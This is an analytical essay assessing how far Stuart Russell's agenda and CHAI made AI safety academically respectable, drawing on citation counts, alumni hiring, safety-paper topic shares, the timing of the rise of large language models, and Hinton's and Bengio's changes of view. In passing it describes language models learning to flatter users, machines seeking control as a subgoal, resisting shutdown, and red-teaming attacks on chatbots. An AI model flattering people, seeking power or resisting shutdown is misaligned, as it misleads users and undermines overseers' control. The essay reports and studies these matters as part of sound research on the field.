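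If Russell had never campaigned, Amodei would still have seen systems fail at Google, and he and his co-authors would still have known Karnofsky and read Bostrom. They would probably have written a similar paper at about the same time. The agenda could have helped most inside the companies. Legg and Norvig had signed the letter before they commented on the draft, and a company can more easily put its name to a safety paper when its senior people have already endorsed the subject. But no one involved has reported that the letter had this effect. According to a summary of the conversation among Anthropic's founders, the paper was partly a political project to build consensus and make concern about safety legitimate among researchers. If so, its authors did not think the letter had already done this.

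The paper and the safety teams were therefore mainly separate causes of academic acceptance, and only a small part of their effect can be credited to the agenda. They also made the agenda more useful to universities. A student who came to Berkeley because of Russell could now write a thesis on reward hacking with standard software and submit it to reviewers who knew the problem from Google. That student might never use an assistance game.

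## What citations, hiring and research topics show

Citations mostly measure the influence of ideas, and hiring records help show the influence of the centre and its teaching. For example, a student who came to Berkeley because of Russell and then wrote a thesis on reward hacking would appear in hiring records, but perhaps not in a count of citations to assistance games. The topics of safety papers show whether other researchers took up the programme Russell proposed. If the agenda was a large cause of academic acceptance, at least some of these records should show its influence.

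### Citations of Russell's work

The ranking site AcademicInfluence.com lists citation counts in its profile of Russell, *Stuart J. Russell*. The profile is undated, but the newest works it lists are from 2023 and had no citations yet, so the counts are probably from about then. The yearly averages below assume this.

| Work | Year | Citations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities document | 2015 | 518 | 65 |
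| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | 455 | 65 |
| The off-switch game | 2016 | 87 | 12 |
| Inverse reward design | 2017 | 261 | 44 |
| A more efficient way to solve assistance games | 2018 | 19 | 4 |
| Attacks on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning | 2019 | 215 | 54 |
| *Older work:* reward shaping | 1999 | 1,833 | 76 |
| *Older work:* learning a distance measure for clustering | 2002 | 3,206 | 153 |

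The list is not very reliable. It credits Russell with a 2,744-citation study of a deworming drug in goats and leaves out *Human Compatible*. But the differences between the agenda's own papers are large enough to be informative.

The research priorities document and the first paper on assistance games, from 2016, each gained about 65 citations a year, only slightly fewer than Russell's well-known paper on reward shaping, so researchers clearly noticed them. Papers that developed assistance games further were cited much less. A 2018 paper made the games easier to solve, which any group using them would want, but it had 19 citations after about five years. A 2020 paper on the advantages of assistance over learning a reward had 13. Most citations of the 2016 paper were therefore probably acknowledgements of the idea rather than signs that people were using it. Some groups building on assistance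 games might have cited only the original, but if there had been many such groups, more of them would probably have needed the later methods.

Papers commonly include ceremonial citations, which are references to work they don't depend on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) cited the open letter and the priorities document in this way, since none of its five problems depended on either. Such citations are poor evidence that the agenda shaped the research, but better evidence that it was respectable, because authors tend to cite work they expect reviewers to respect.

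Citations of a method paper don't always reflect interest in safety. An engineer who trains a chatbot on human comparisons may cite the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences only to name the technique. Philosophers and lawyers who never submit to a machine learning conference can cite *Superintelligence*. Citation totals for these works would therefore measure different things, and ranking the works by them would not show which did more for acceptance. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, warn that citations are at best a measure of how much people discuss a paper. They also found that papers on the edge of safety, such as those on interpretability, can dominate a ranking because they have wider audiences.

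Citations also miss much of the influence of textbooks and talks. According to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), the fourth edition of the textbook includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. A student who learns about assistance games there has no reason to look up the originals. The textbook's own citation count, almost 28,000, can't be used to measure the agenda's influence, because the profile lists it under the 1995 edition, which came out long before the agenda.

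The same report reproduces endorsements of *Human Compatible* by three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". Such a change of mind could influence students and colleagues without producing citations. But people write endorsements to help a book, and they do not always act on them. Bengio called it "essential reading", yet by his own later account it did not change what he worked on.

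Researchers may also use Russell's vocabulary without citing him. In a study of safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller call for "a unified effort toward human-compatible AI" but cite neither the book nor the centre. Their short history of AI safety credits the philosophy to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and the technical agenda based on it to *Concrete Problems*. They cite Russell as a co-author of a paper on regulation, which they used to compile vocabulary for AI *ethics*, and as one of many contributors to an international report. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. That is a real possibility here, but one borrowed phrase is weak evidence, and almost any lack of citations could be explained away like this.

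### CHAI's share of the early research

CHAI's output is easier to see. Riedel and Deibel catalogued research up to 2020 on the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society. They included only papers motivated by concern about such AI, and left out those that would probably have been written anyway. This excludes most of the work on decision trees and noisy labels that makes up much of the broadest counts of safety research.

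Riedel and Deibel name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. This was a considerable achievement for CHAI, a university centre only four years old, but the field was also very small. The database has 92 technical papers for 2019, including preprints but not blog posts, so a centre with about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could make a visible difference. The other three organisations did not owe their safety research to Russell. They would have continued it without CHAI, and they might have hired some of the people who went to Berkeley.

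The field may already have been spreading beyond organisations with an explicit interest in the safety of transformative AI. Those organisations produced 73 of the 92 papers in 2019 and 50 of the 82 in 2020, so the number from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32, or from 21% of the total to 39%. Riedel and Deibel could not explain why the total fell, but suspected that they had missed recent papers or that the pandemic had interfered. Two years of incomplete data cannot establish a trend, but they fit the surveys in which conference authors had become more favourable by 2019.

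### Where CHAI's students and postdocs went

At least six of CHAI's former doctoral students and postdocs have become professors, according to CHAI's *Our People* and progress reports.

| Name | At CHAI as | Professor at |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctoral student, until 2017 | Stanford |
| Jaime Fisac | Doctoral student | Princeton, from 2020 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student | MIT, from 2021 |
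| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Oregon State |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctoral student, graduated 2022–23 | Carnegie Mellon |
| Erdem Bıyık | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Southern California, from 2023 |

Hadfield-Menell's appointment is the clearest sign of acceptance. He wrote the first paper on assistance games with Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. CHAI (2020) announced that he would go to MIT, shortly after Fisac started at Princeton. Russell reported that, as far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired by a major university after a job talk about misalignment and Russell's new model of AI. He was therefore offered the post after presenting the agenda's argument as his main research, before ChatGPT and before safety papers became common at the main conferences.

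The other appointments are harder to interpret. Sadigh studies how robots and people interact, and Mohan works mainly on causal inference. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had published since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals. One of his examples is about easing congestion on roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. CHAI saw it as an early study of many people dealing with many AI systems, but a hiring committee could have seen it simply as good robotics. Counting such appointments as acceptance of AI safety would repeat the relabelling problem, this time in the agenda's favour.

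At least one chain of advisers and students spans two generations. Bıyık earned his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, came to Berkeley to work with Russell and Dragan, and then became a professor in Los Angeles. If his students work on how machines can learn what people want, they will be a third generation. Such chains take years to form, so counting professors now may underestimate CHAI's eventual contribution.

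Many of CHAI's other alumni left for industry or non-profit groups:

- Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins to OpenAI.
- Adam Gleave founded FAR AI, a safety research organisation.
- Lawrence Chan joined METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities.
- Dan Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety.

These people may have done a great deal for AI safety, but they left for industry and so did not add to university faculties. Some of CHAI's work therefore strengthened the industry teams, which gave academics research problems and methods. The agenda thus helped produce the industry work that is usually treated as its rival.

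### Training and selection

Some of CHAI's successful alumni would have worked on AI safety wherever they had studied, so a list of them does not show how much CHAI changed them. CHAI's own biographies help to separate these people, whom it simply selected, from those whom Russell and his colleagues influenced.

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013, after a master's degree at MIT under Kaelbling, who later signed the open letter. According to CHAI, he turned towards AI safety while at Berkeley. Fisac was a doctoral student in control and robotics whose interest in AI safety began with Russell's 2016 course. Russell says that CHAI's courses also drew in Smitha Milli, who worked on several papers about assistance and obedience. These students were already at Berkeley or would probably have had other careers in AI, so they are good evidence that the agenda recruited people.

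Shah, by contrast, began his doctorate in 2014 on programming languages and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI let him change subject without leaving his university. Daniel Filan had already co-written a paper on machines that modify their own goals before he studied under Russell. Steven Wang, an engineer at the centre, became interested in AI safety through the 80,000 Hours career guide. People like these would probably have joined MIRI, DeepMind or a similar organisation if CHAI had not existed.

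CHAI could still affect where their ideas appeared. Andrew Critch came to the centre from MIRI, where he had been working on how two computer programs could cooperate if each could read the other's code. This is difficult because one program will cooperate if it can verify that the other will, which depends on whether the other can verify that the first will, and so on without end. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured a solution for programs with limited computing resources, but had struggled to state it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch first developed the proof at MIRI, finished the review process at CHAI and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The idea and much of the work came from MIRI, and CHAI helped to turn them into a paper that academics outside the community might read.

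Other evidence of CHAI's influence is ambiguous in the same way. A little over half of the participants in its 2020 workshop said it had significantly changed their work. But the organisers had chosen them from recommendations by earlier participants, so they were unusually open to persuasion, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. In the autumn of 2020, a record six new doctoral students joined CHAI to study with Russell and Dragan. A growing number of Berkeley applicants also named the centre, but many must have been interested already, or they would not have known to name it.

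### Professors who came by other routes

Steinhardt, Grosse, Bowman and Krueger all became professors who work on AI safety, and none of them was Russell's student. Grosse was first known for deep learning and Bowman for language research. All four would probably have become professors without the agenda. Steinhardt and Krueger were concerned about AI before the open letter, so at least those two would probably have worked on safety anyway.

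They did have some ties to CHAI, however. Steinhardt joined the same department at Berkeley and spoke at CHAI's technical seminar. Krueger and Critch wrote a long report in 2020 on how 29 areas of AI research bear on human survival, and Russell listed Krueger among the centre's affiliates in 2023. These researchers had not needed CHAI to get started, but it gave them colleagues, an audience and sometimes co-authors.

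This overlap also makes CHAI's membership a poor measure of its effect. The centre lists Hendrycks as an alumnus, but his plan to win researchers over with interesting problems owed more to *Concrete Problems* than to Russell's argument. Its faculty list now also includes Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and health care, and Serina Chang, who works on public health. Their posts at Berkeley are not evidence that the university wanted more people to study how to control capable machines.

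Former CHAI students and postdocs are probably a small minority of the professors who now work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's deep learning grants alone went to 23 researchers, and of the recipients already mentioned, only Hadfield-Menell is in the table above. CHAI alumni mattered more in the early years. In 2020 and 2021, when few departments had anyone working on AI safety, two of the most prestigious departments hired from CHAI.

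### Who connects safety with ethics

The 2015 priorities document put the control of advanced AI alongside law, ethics and the economy. If the agenda had organised the field this way, we might expect safety researchers to work closely with ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller tested how closely the two groups work together by mapping co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two relevant papers in their collection of conference papers. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

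Roytburg and Miller then looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. This would be consistent with the agenda having had a large effect, because a few eminent researchers with links to both fields could have had a great deal of influence.

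But most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, because prolific authors connect most of machine learning, whatever the subject. The collapse is also less dramatic than it sounds, since the 100 best-connected authors include the entire top 1%.

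The headline figure overstates how isolated the two fields are. A better measure of separation is the share of researcher pairs that a short chain can connect. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, which is a real but moderate gap. Just over half of the authors (2,328 of 4,564) also had a record that mixed safety and ethics vocabulary.

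None of these figures shows whether the connecting authors came from CHAI. Co-authorship data also omit contact such as lectures, reviews and conversations with colleagues, through which Russell's advocacy would most likely have worked. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that the agenda unified the field, but it doesn't show how much the agenda made safety respectable.

### What safety researchers study

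The agenda's technical programme has had much less influence than its people have. Silva sorted the 2,182 safety papers in the narrow count for 2020 to 2025 into 19 topics, and the three largest topics account for 72% of them.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Try to make a model misbehave | 422 | 19.3% |
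| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models that are hard to check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop theories of rational machines | 37 | 1.7% |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from several AI systems together | 19 | 0.9% |

Silva adapted the topics from published research agendas, including one that Russell co-wrote in 2025, but assistance games are not one of the topics. Silva puts scalable oversight and multi-agent safety in one group of 132 papers. The group's title also includes value learning, but Silva gives no separate figure for it.

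Russell wanted researchers to rebuild AI around lasting uncertainty about what people want. Interpretability and red-teaming do not require this, since researchers in both areas usually examine or attack a model that is already trained. Alignment training is closer to Russell's concern because it often uses human judgements to shape a model's behaviour. But the standard method, which descends from the 2017 preferences paper, leaves out the lasting uncertainty. Even crediting the agenda with every paper on alignment training, scalable oversight and multi-agent safety would give it 530 papers, or 24%.

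This count is somewhat unfair to the agenda. Silva did not include IJCAI or the conferences on robotics and on reasoning under uncertainty, where CHAI published some of its main papers. The narrow definition, which covers highly capable systems, might also have excluded a paper about a robot arm that learns a person's preferences. But wider counts from before the language models had similar results. Juric and colleagues considered value alignment the most important long-term subject in AI safety, but it was a small part of their count, and interruptibility, which includes the off-switch problem, was an even smaller one. They thought near-term uses in medicine, transport and other areas were driving most of the field's growth.

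Russell could reply that CHAI's researchers have shown that many methods from other safety groups can be described as special cases of assistance games. When a person compares two answers, corrects a robot's movement or gives a demonstration, the machine can treat each of these as a choice that reveals something about the person's preferences. This result may be valuable, but a mathematical relationship doesn't show that the methods came from assistance games. Christiano and his colleagues published their method in 2017, three years before CHAI's paper setting out this unified account.

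Even CHAI worked on topics outside the programme. Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others showed in 2019 that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning can fail against an opponent trained to exploit them. CHAI researchers later beat superhuman Go programs with a simple strategy that would not fool a person. This work resembles red-teaming. Russell's report for the year to May 2023 lists 13 of his publications, none with assistance games in the title, although the centre still counted assistance games among its main subjects. CHAI's students helped build the field that emerged, but much of their work was outside the research that had made the centre distinctive.

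The change in topics over time supports the same conclusion. Papers about attacking, defending, testing or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to about 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Researchers kept working on it, with about six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but its share fell because work on more practical topics grew.

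All this is evidence against the agenda's technical programme having caused the surge in papers, but the agenda may still have helped make AI safety respectable. A researcher can test chatbots for dangerous answers without using assistance games, but still needs reviewers who consider AI safety a legitimate subject. Russell may have helped persuade those reviewers. Research topics can't show whether he did, because they would look much the same if industry alone had made safety respectable.

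The way authors present their work is slightly more informative. Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts do not describe any harm. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Evidently, conferences will accept a safety paper that does not argue that AI is dangerous. This may be because safety has become an ordinary academic subject, whose members no longer need to justify it each time, or because many of them never shared Russell's concern and only adopted the name.

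Workshops are the best evidence that the agenda changed AI safety's standing at these conferences. Russell's report lists legitimacy as one of CHAI's goals, which it aimed to gain by being open in papers and talks about its concern with risk. Hadfield-Menell organised workshops on reliable machine learning at NeurIPS in 2016 and ICML in 2017, and one called Aligned AI at NeurIPS in 2018. These brought AI safety to the conferences whose authors answered the 2016 survey, in the years when opinion was probably changing fastest. CHAI was not alone, since Steinhardt had already run a safety workshop at ICML, but its students were active at these conferences while safety papers were still rare on the main programme.

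## The effect of large language models

Safety papers were still rare on those main programmes when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models may have caused the later surge in safety papers by themselves, in which case the surge would have happened even without Russell's campaign.

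This explanation combines three claims: publication rose steeply only after ChatGPT, large language models gave every laboratory a system that visibly failed to do what people wanted, and well-known sceptics changed their minds because of the models. The first two would account for the increase in papers, and the third for some of the change in opinion.

### The timing of the surge

Researchers need time to run experiments on a new system and write them up, and conferences usually take place about six months after their paper deadlines. Many of the authors in Silva's count for 2023 had therefore finished their work before they could study ChatGPT.

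| Conference in 2023 | Deadline for papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | August 2022 | 1,720 |
| ICLR | September 2022 | 1,573 |
| ACL | January 2023 | 1,072 |
| ICML | January 2023 | 1,828 |
| NeurIPS | May 2023 | 3,218 |
| EMNLP | June 2023 | 1,046 |

Authors had to submit about 3,300 of these papers before ChatGPT was released, and another 2,900 within two months of its release. The first full test of ChatGPT's effect is therefore 2024, when safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, which fits the timing well. The earlier rise, from 0.7% in 2021–2022 to 1.5% in 2023, would also fit if safety made up about 2.6% of the papers at NeurIPS and EMNLP and stayed at its old level elsewhere, but Silva does not give yearly figures for each conference.

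The conferences were also growing, but this explains little of the surge in safety papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows five large conferences from 2017 to 2025 and finds moderate growth until 2021, faster growth from 2022 and the fastest from 2023. ICLR accepted about nineteen times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. But if safety had kept its 2023 share of the papers in Silva's count, there would have been about 300 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282.

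The apparent effect of language models on safety research depends on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026), a study of neglected AI risks, uses a wider definition and counts about 600 safety papers at the main machine learning and language conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose only from 9% to 12%, while the share on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) rose from about 15% to about 50%. The largest safety topic was "information hazards", not loss of control. Language models may therefore explain most of the growth in safety research on highly capable systems, but safety research in the wider sense was already well established and grew more slowly than research on the models themselves.

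### What the models made possible

A language model learns to predict text. A person who asks it a question wants a true and useful answer, but the most likely continuation of the text may be false or offensive. Companies reduce this mismatch by training the model on human judgements of its answers. However, people often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to flatter them. This is a mild case of the problem Russell had described, and after 2022 anyone with a web browser could observe it.

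Large language models also made AI safety easier to study. Most of the experiments that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested required a student to build a small artificial world and train an agent in it, and the results applied only to that agent. With a chatbot, a student could write a few hundred dangerous requests, reword them, and have another program count how often the model complied. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count rely on automated measurements of this general kind, and only about 1% include a study with human participants.

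Open-weight models made safety research even easier. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that publishes them lets anyone run, inspect and retrain the model. Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. A researcher who has the weights can calculate which changes to a request make a forbidden answer more likely, then try the altered request on commercial chatbots. Almost 38% of safety papers analyse what happens inside a model, which is rarely possible when its maker keeps the weights private. Some of this work predates Llama, since interpretability was already the largest part of the small safety literature in 2020. But the need for weights may help explain why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not set off a similar surge, since its weights were private and earlier open models were much weaker.

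Companies also wanted the research. A firm that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and refuse to help with crimes, so students who could work on these problems had good job prospects. Silva argues that the safety frameworks published by AI developers also determine which tests researchers build, and so which research gets funded and published. But Silva's own figures suggest that this influence is limited. The frameworks concentrate on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while very few of the conference papers are mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy models. Academics seem to have worked on what they could easily measure.

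Government institutes came too late to start the surge. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, after researchers had submitted the 4,777 papers that appeared at AAAI and ICLR in 2024. An international network of the institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes could have helped to sustain the growth in 2025.

The second claim is therefore true, but convenience seems to have attracted researchers to the models more than alarm did. Fewer than 1% of safety papers draw on evidence from deployed systems. Academics had themselves provoked most of the failures they studied.

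### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in early May 2023, partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about AI. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he now thought they were close to doing so. In Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he says he had previously believed this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

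Hinton changed his view partly because models with far fewer connections than a human brain seemed to know a thousand times as much as a person, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Copies of a model running on different machines can also share whatever any of them learns, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* likewise presents him as worried that digital intelligence has an advantage over human intelligence. Another turning point, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, was that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, so Hinton's change of view did not depend on ChatGPT alone.

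None of this came from Russell. But when Hinton explained why such machines would be dangerous, he gave an argument that Russell, Bostrom and Omohundro had made before him. He called the difficulty the alignment problem, and said a machine would soon realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal" because it helps with almost any other goal. The models had changed his estimate of when the danger would arrive, but the argument that it was a danger was more than a decade old.

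Bengio's account more clearly separates the effect of the beneficial AI argument from that of language models, because he had already read the argument in *Human Compatible* and carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way". He attributes this partly to his general optimism. The systems in his laboratory were also so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. And he thought that if human-level AI was decades away, it would probably work quite differently from the systems of the time, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it.

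ChatGPT gradually removed both reasons. TIME describes Bengio's reaction to it as "visceral", but he writes that he first looked for its failures and found some. He became more impressed over the next month or two, and then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had thought current methods lacked. As far as he could tell, its designers had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Human-level AI might therefore come soon and resemble existing systems. He read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

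In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as saying of the period three years earlier, "That's roughly when I started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks". But in 2023 he had written that Russell's book made him more aware of that possibility in 2019. The 2023 account is more likely to be right because he wrote it closer to the events. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* also reproduces a public exchange from 2019, in which Bengio took part, about whether capable machines would seek power or resist shutdown, and praises him for facilitating it.

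Russell's argument alone had not changed what Bengio did. But it may have affected how he interpreted ChatGPT, since he already knew why a machine more capable than people might be hard to control. He ends his 2023 account by urging AI researchers to discuss "what if we succeed?", which is nearly the heading that Russell and Norvig had used in their textbook since the 1990s. Russell was not the only person who had prepared him, since Bengio also thanks Krueger, his former student, who had argued with him about the danger for years.

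Other sceptics saw the same models and were not persuaded. LeCun, who had debated Russell in 2019, still does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. Ng responded to the concern of 2023 with a letter whose title begins "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!", although he wrote that he respected many of the scientists who were worried. The typical conference author did not follow Hinton and Bengio either. In the October 2023 survey, respondents expected powerful AI much sooner than they had the year before, but their support for safety research had hardly changed. The third claim holds for two very eminent people, and their change of view probably did more to make the concern acceptable to voice than to increase the number of researchers who shared it.

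### The May 2023 statement

Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories of a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Hendrycks, released on 30 May 2023. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

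The academic signatories included Russell; Norvig; Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; Dawn Song of Berkeley, the most cited scholar in computer security; and professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At least ten prominent signatories of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* also signed this statement. That 2015 letter did not say AI endangered humanity. Horvitz's signature is the most striking, because he and Dietterich had written in 2015 that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. No leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed when the press release appeared.

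The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its introduction that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it aimed to show how many experts shared them. Hendrycks told O'Brien of the Associated Press that many signatories had been "silently speaking among each other". Krueger, who helped push for the statement, told O'Brien that people used to mock his concern about extinction. Hendrycks had a reason to suggest that many experts had privately agreed, but he could hardly have collected these signatures in a few weeks from people who had never considered the question.

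This evidence supports both explanations. If researchers still needed encouragement to mention extinction in 2023, the 2015 letter had not made the topic respectable, and language models did. But if many of them were already worried in private, earlier advocates may have persuaded them, and the models then made them willing to speak. The models could also have caused that worry a few months before, and the signatures do not show which happened.

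### Whether the field was ready for the models

Defenders of the agenda can reply that language models had such a quick effect because the people, terms and research problems were already in place. One sign of this is that support for safety research had already risen by 2019 and was almost the same in 2022, before ChatGPT.

The 2022 survey came two years after GPT-3 and a few months after PaLM, so it can rule out ChatGPT as the cause of the earlier rise in support, but not language models in general. The other survey that found higher support before ChatGPT, from 2019, came before GPT-3, but it defined safety research more broadly than the others and did not ask about Russell's problem. Early language models could therefore have contributed to the rise between 2016 and 2022 in the share of researchers who thought that problem important.

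The evidence about people is stronger. Researchers who changed their minds in 2023 could join an existing group within months. In March 2023 FLI, which had organised the 2015 letter, organised another that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including Bengio's. A literature on AI safety already existed when Bengio decided to read about it. In May 2024, he, Hinton, Russell and others published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell described it as a consensus paper by leading experts.

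Without that group, academics would still have studied how language models fail, but perhaps under other names. Security researchers could have studied attacks that make a chatbot break its rules, and reliability specialists could have studied invented facts. The boundaries are already somewhat arbitrary. Under Silva's rules, a method for keeping training data private counts as ethics, but an attack that extracts such data from a language model counts as safety. A paper that found alignment training harmed speakers of African American English was classed as ethics. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Research on supervising machines more capable than their supervisors is harder to place in another field, but it makes up only about 5% of the narrow safety count.

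The field's readiness also had several sources. *Concrete Problems* and the industry teams supplied many of the research problems, and donors paid for many of the researchers. Russell contributed more to the vocabulary, since he was writing about value alignment in 2014, and to the supply of established professors who would supervise or review the work. If the field was ready in 2023, the agenda deserves part of the credit.

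### AI ethics as a comparison

Between 2020 and 2025, when large language models arrived, safety's share of the papers in Silva's count rose about thirteenfold, while the share for AI ethics, a neighbouring subject, stayed between 5% and 7%. At the seven general and language conferences, the share for ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

Language models also changed what ethics researchers worked on. Silva found about 79 papers that focus on race and study language models or other generative systems, one from 2020 and 37 from 2025. All but three describe the harm in terms of ethics. The number of ethics papers grew almost fourfold over the period, roughly in step with the conferences, so their share of the field stayed about the same.

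Safety grew faster than ethics, which is good evidence that the models did not automatically raise the share of every subject concerned with AI's harms. Something about safety made it grow faster. But the comparison is also a problem for defenders of the agenda, because if a subject only needed to be ready when the models arrived, ethics should have grown at least as fast. In 2020 ethics had 318 papers to safety's 34, along with its own conferences, an established vocabulary and many experienced reviewers.

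Several other differences could explain why ethics research did not grow as much as safety research. Safety had more funding and commercial demand, and many of its experiments were easier to automate. Part of the gap also comes from Silva's definitions. Silva counted research on attacking models as safety only when it moved to chatbots, but counted research on biased models as ethics all along. Some people may also have written safety papers instead of ethics papers, in which case the growth of safety slowed the growth of ethics. The comparison with ethics therefore shows that language models were not enough by themselves, but not how much safety would have grown without Russell.

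### How much sooner the response came

The surge came almost as soon as conference deadlines allowed, which suggests that many researchers were already prepared to work on AI safety. If nobody had worked on it before 2022, professors would have had to learn the subject before supervising students, and a doctorate takes about five years. The surge might have come two to four years later.

The agenda's own contribution is smaller than this for two reasons. First, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* finds that topics in AI generally grow in sudden jumps, so a topic can rise quickly without long preparation. Second, even without the agenda, there would still have been Bostrom's readers, Open Philanthropy, the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and researchers such as Steinhardt and Krueger, and they could have supplied most of the problems and many of the reviewers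 in 2023.

A reasonable guess is that the agenda brought the academic response forward by about a year, though it may not have changed the timing at all. Without the agenda, any delay would probably have been shortest for research on attacks on chatbots, which needed little more than a model and a list of requests. It would probably have been longer for university posts and research on what people want from machines, because these depended more on professors who had taken up the subject before the models arrived.
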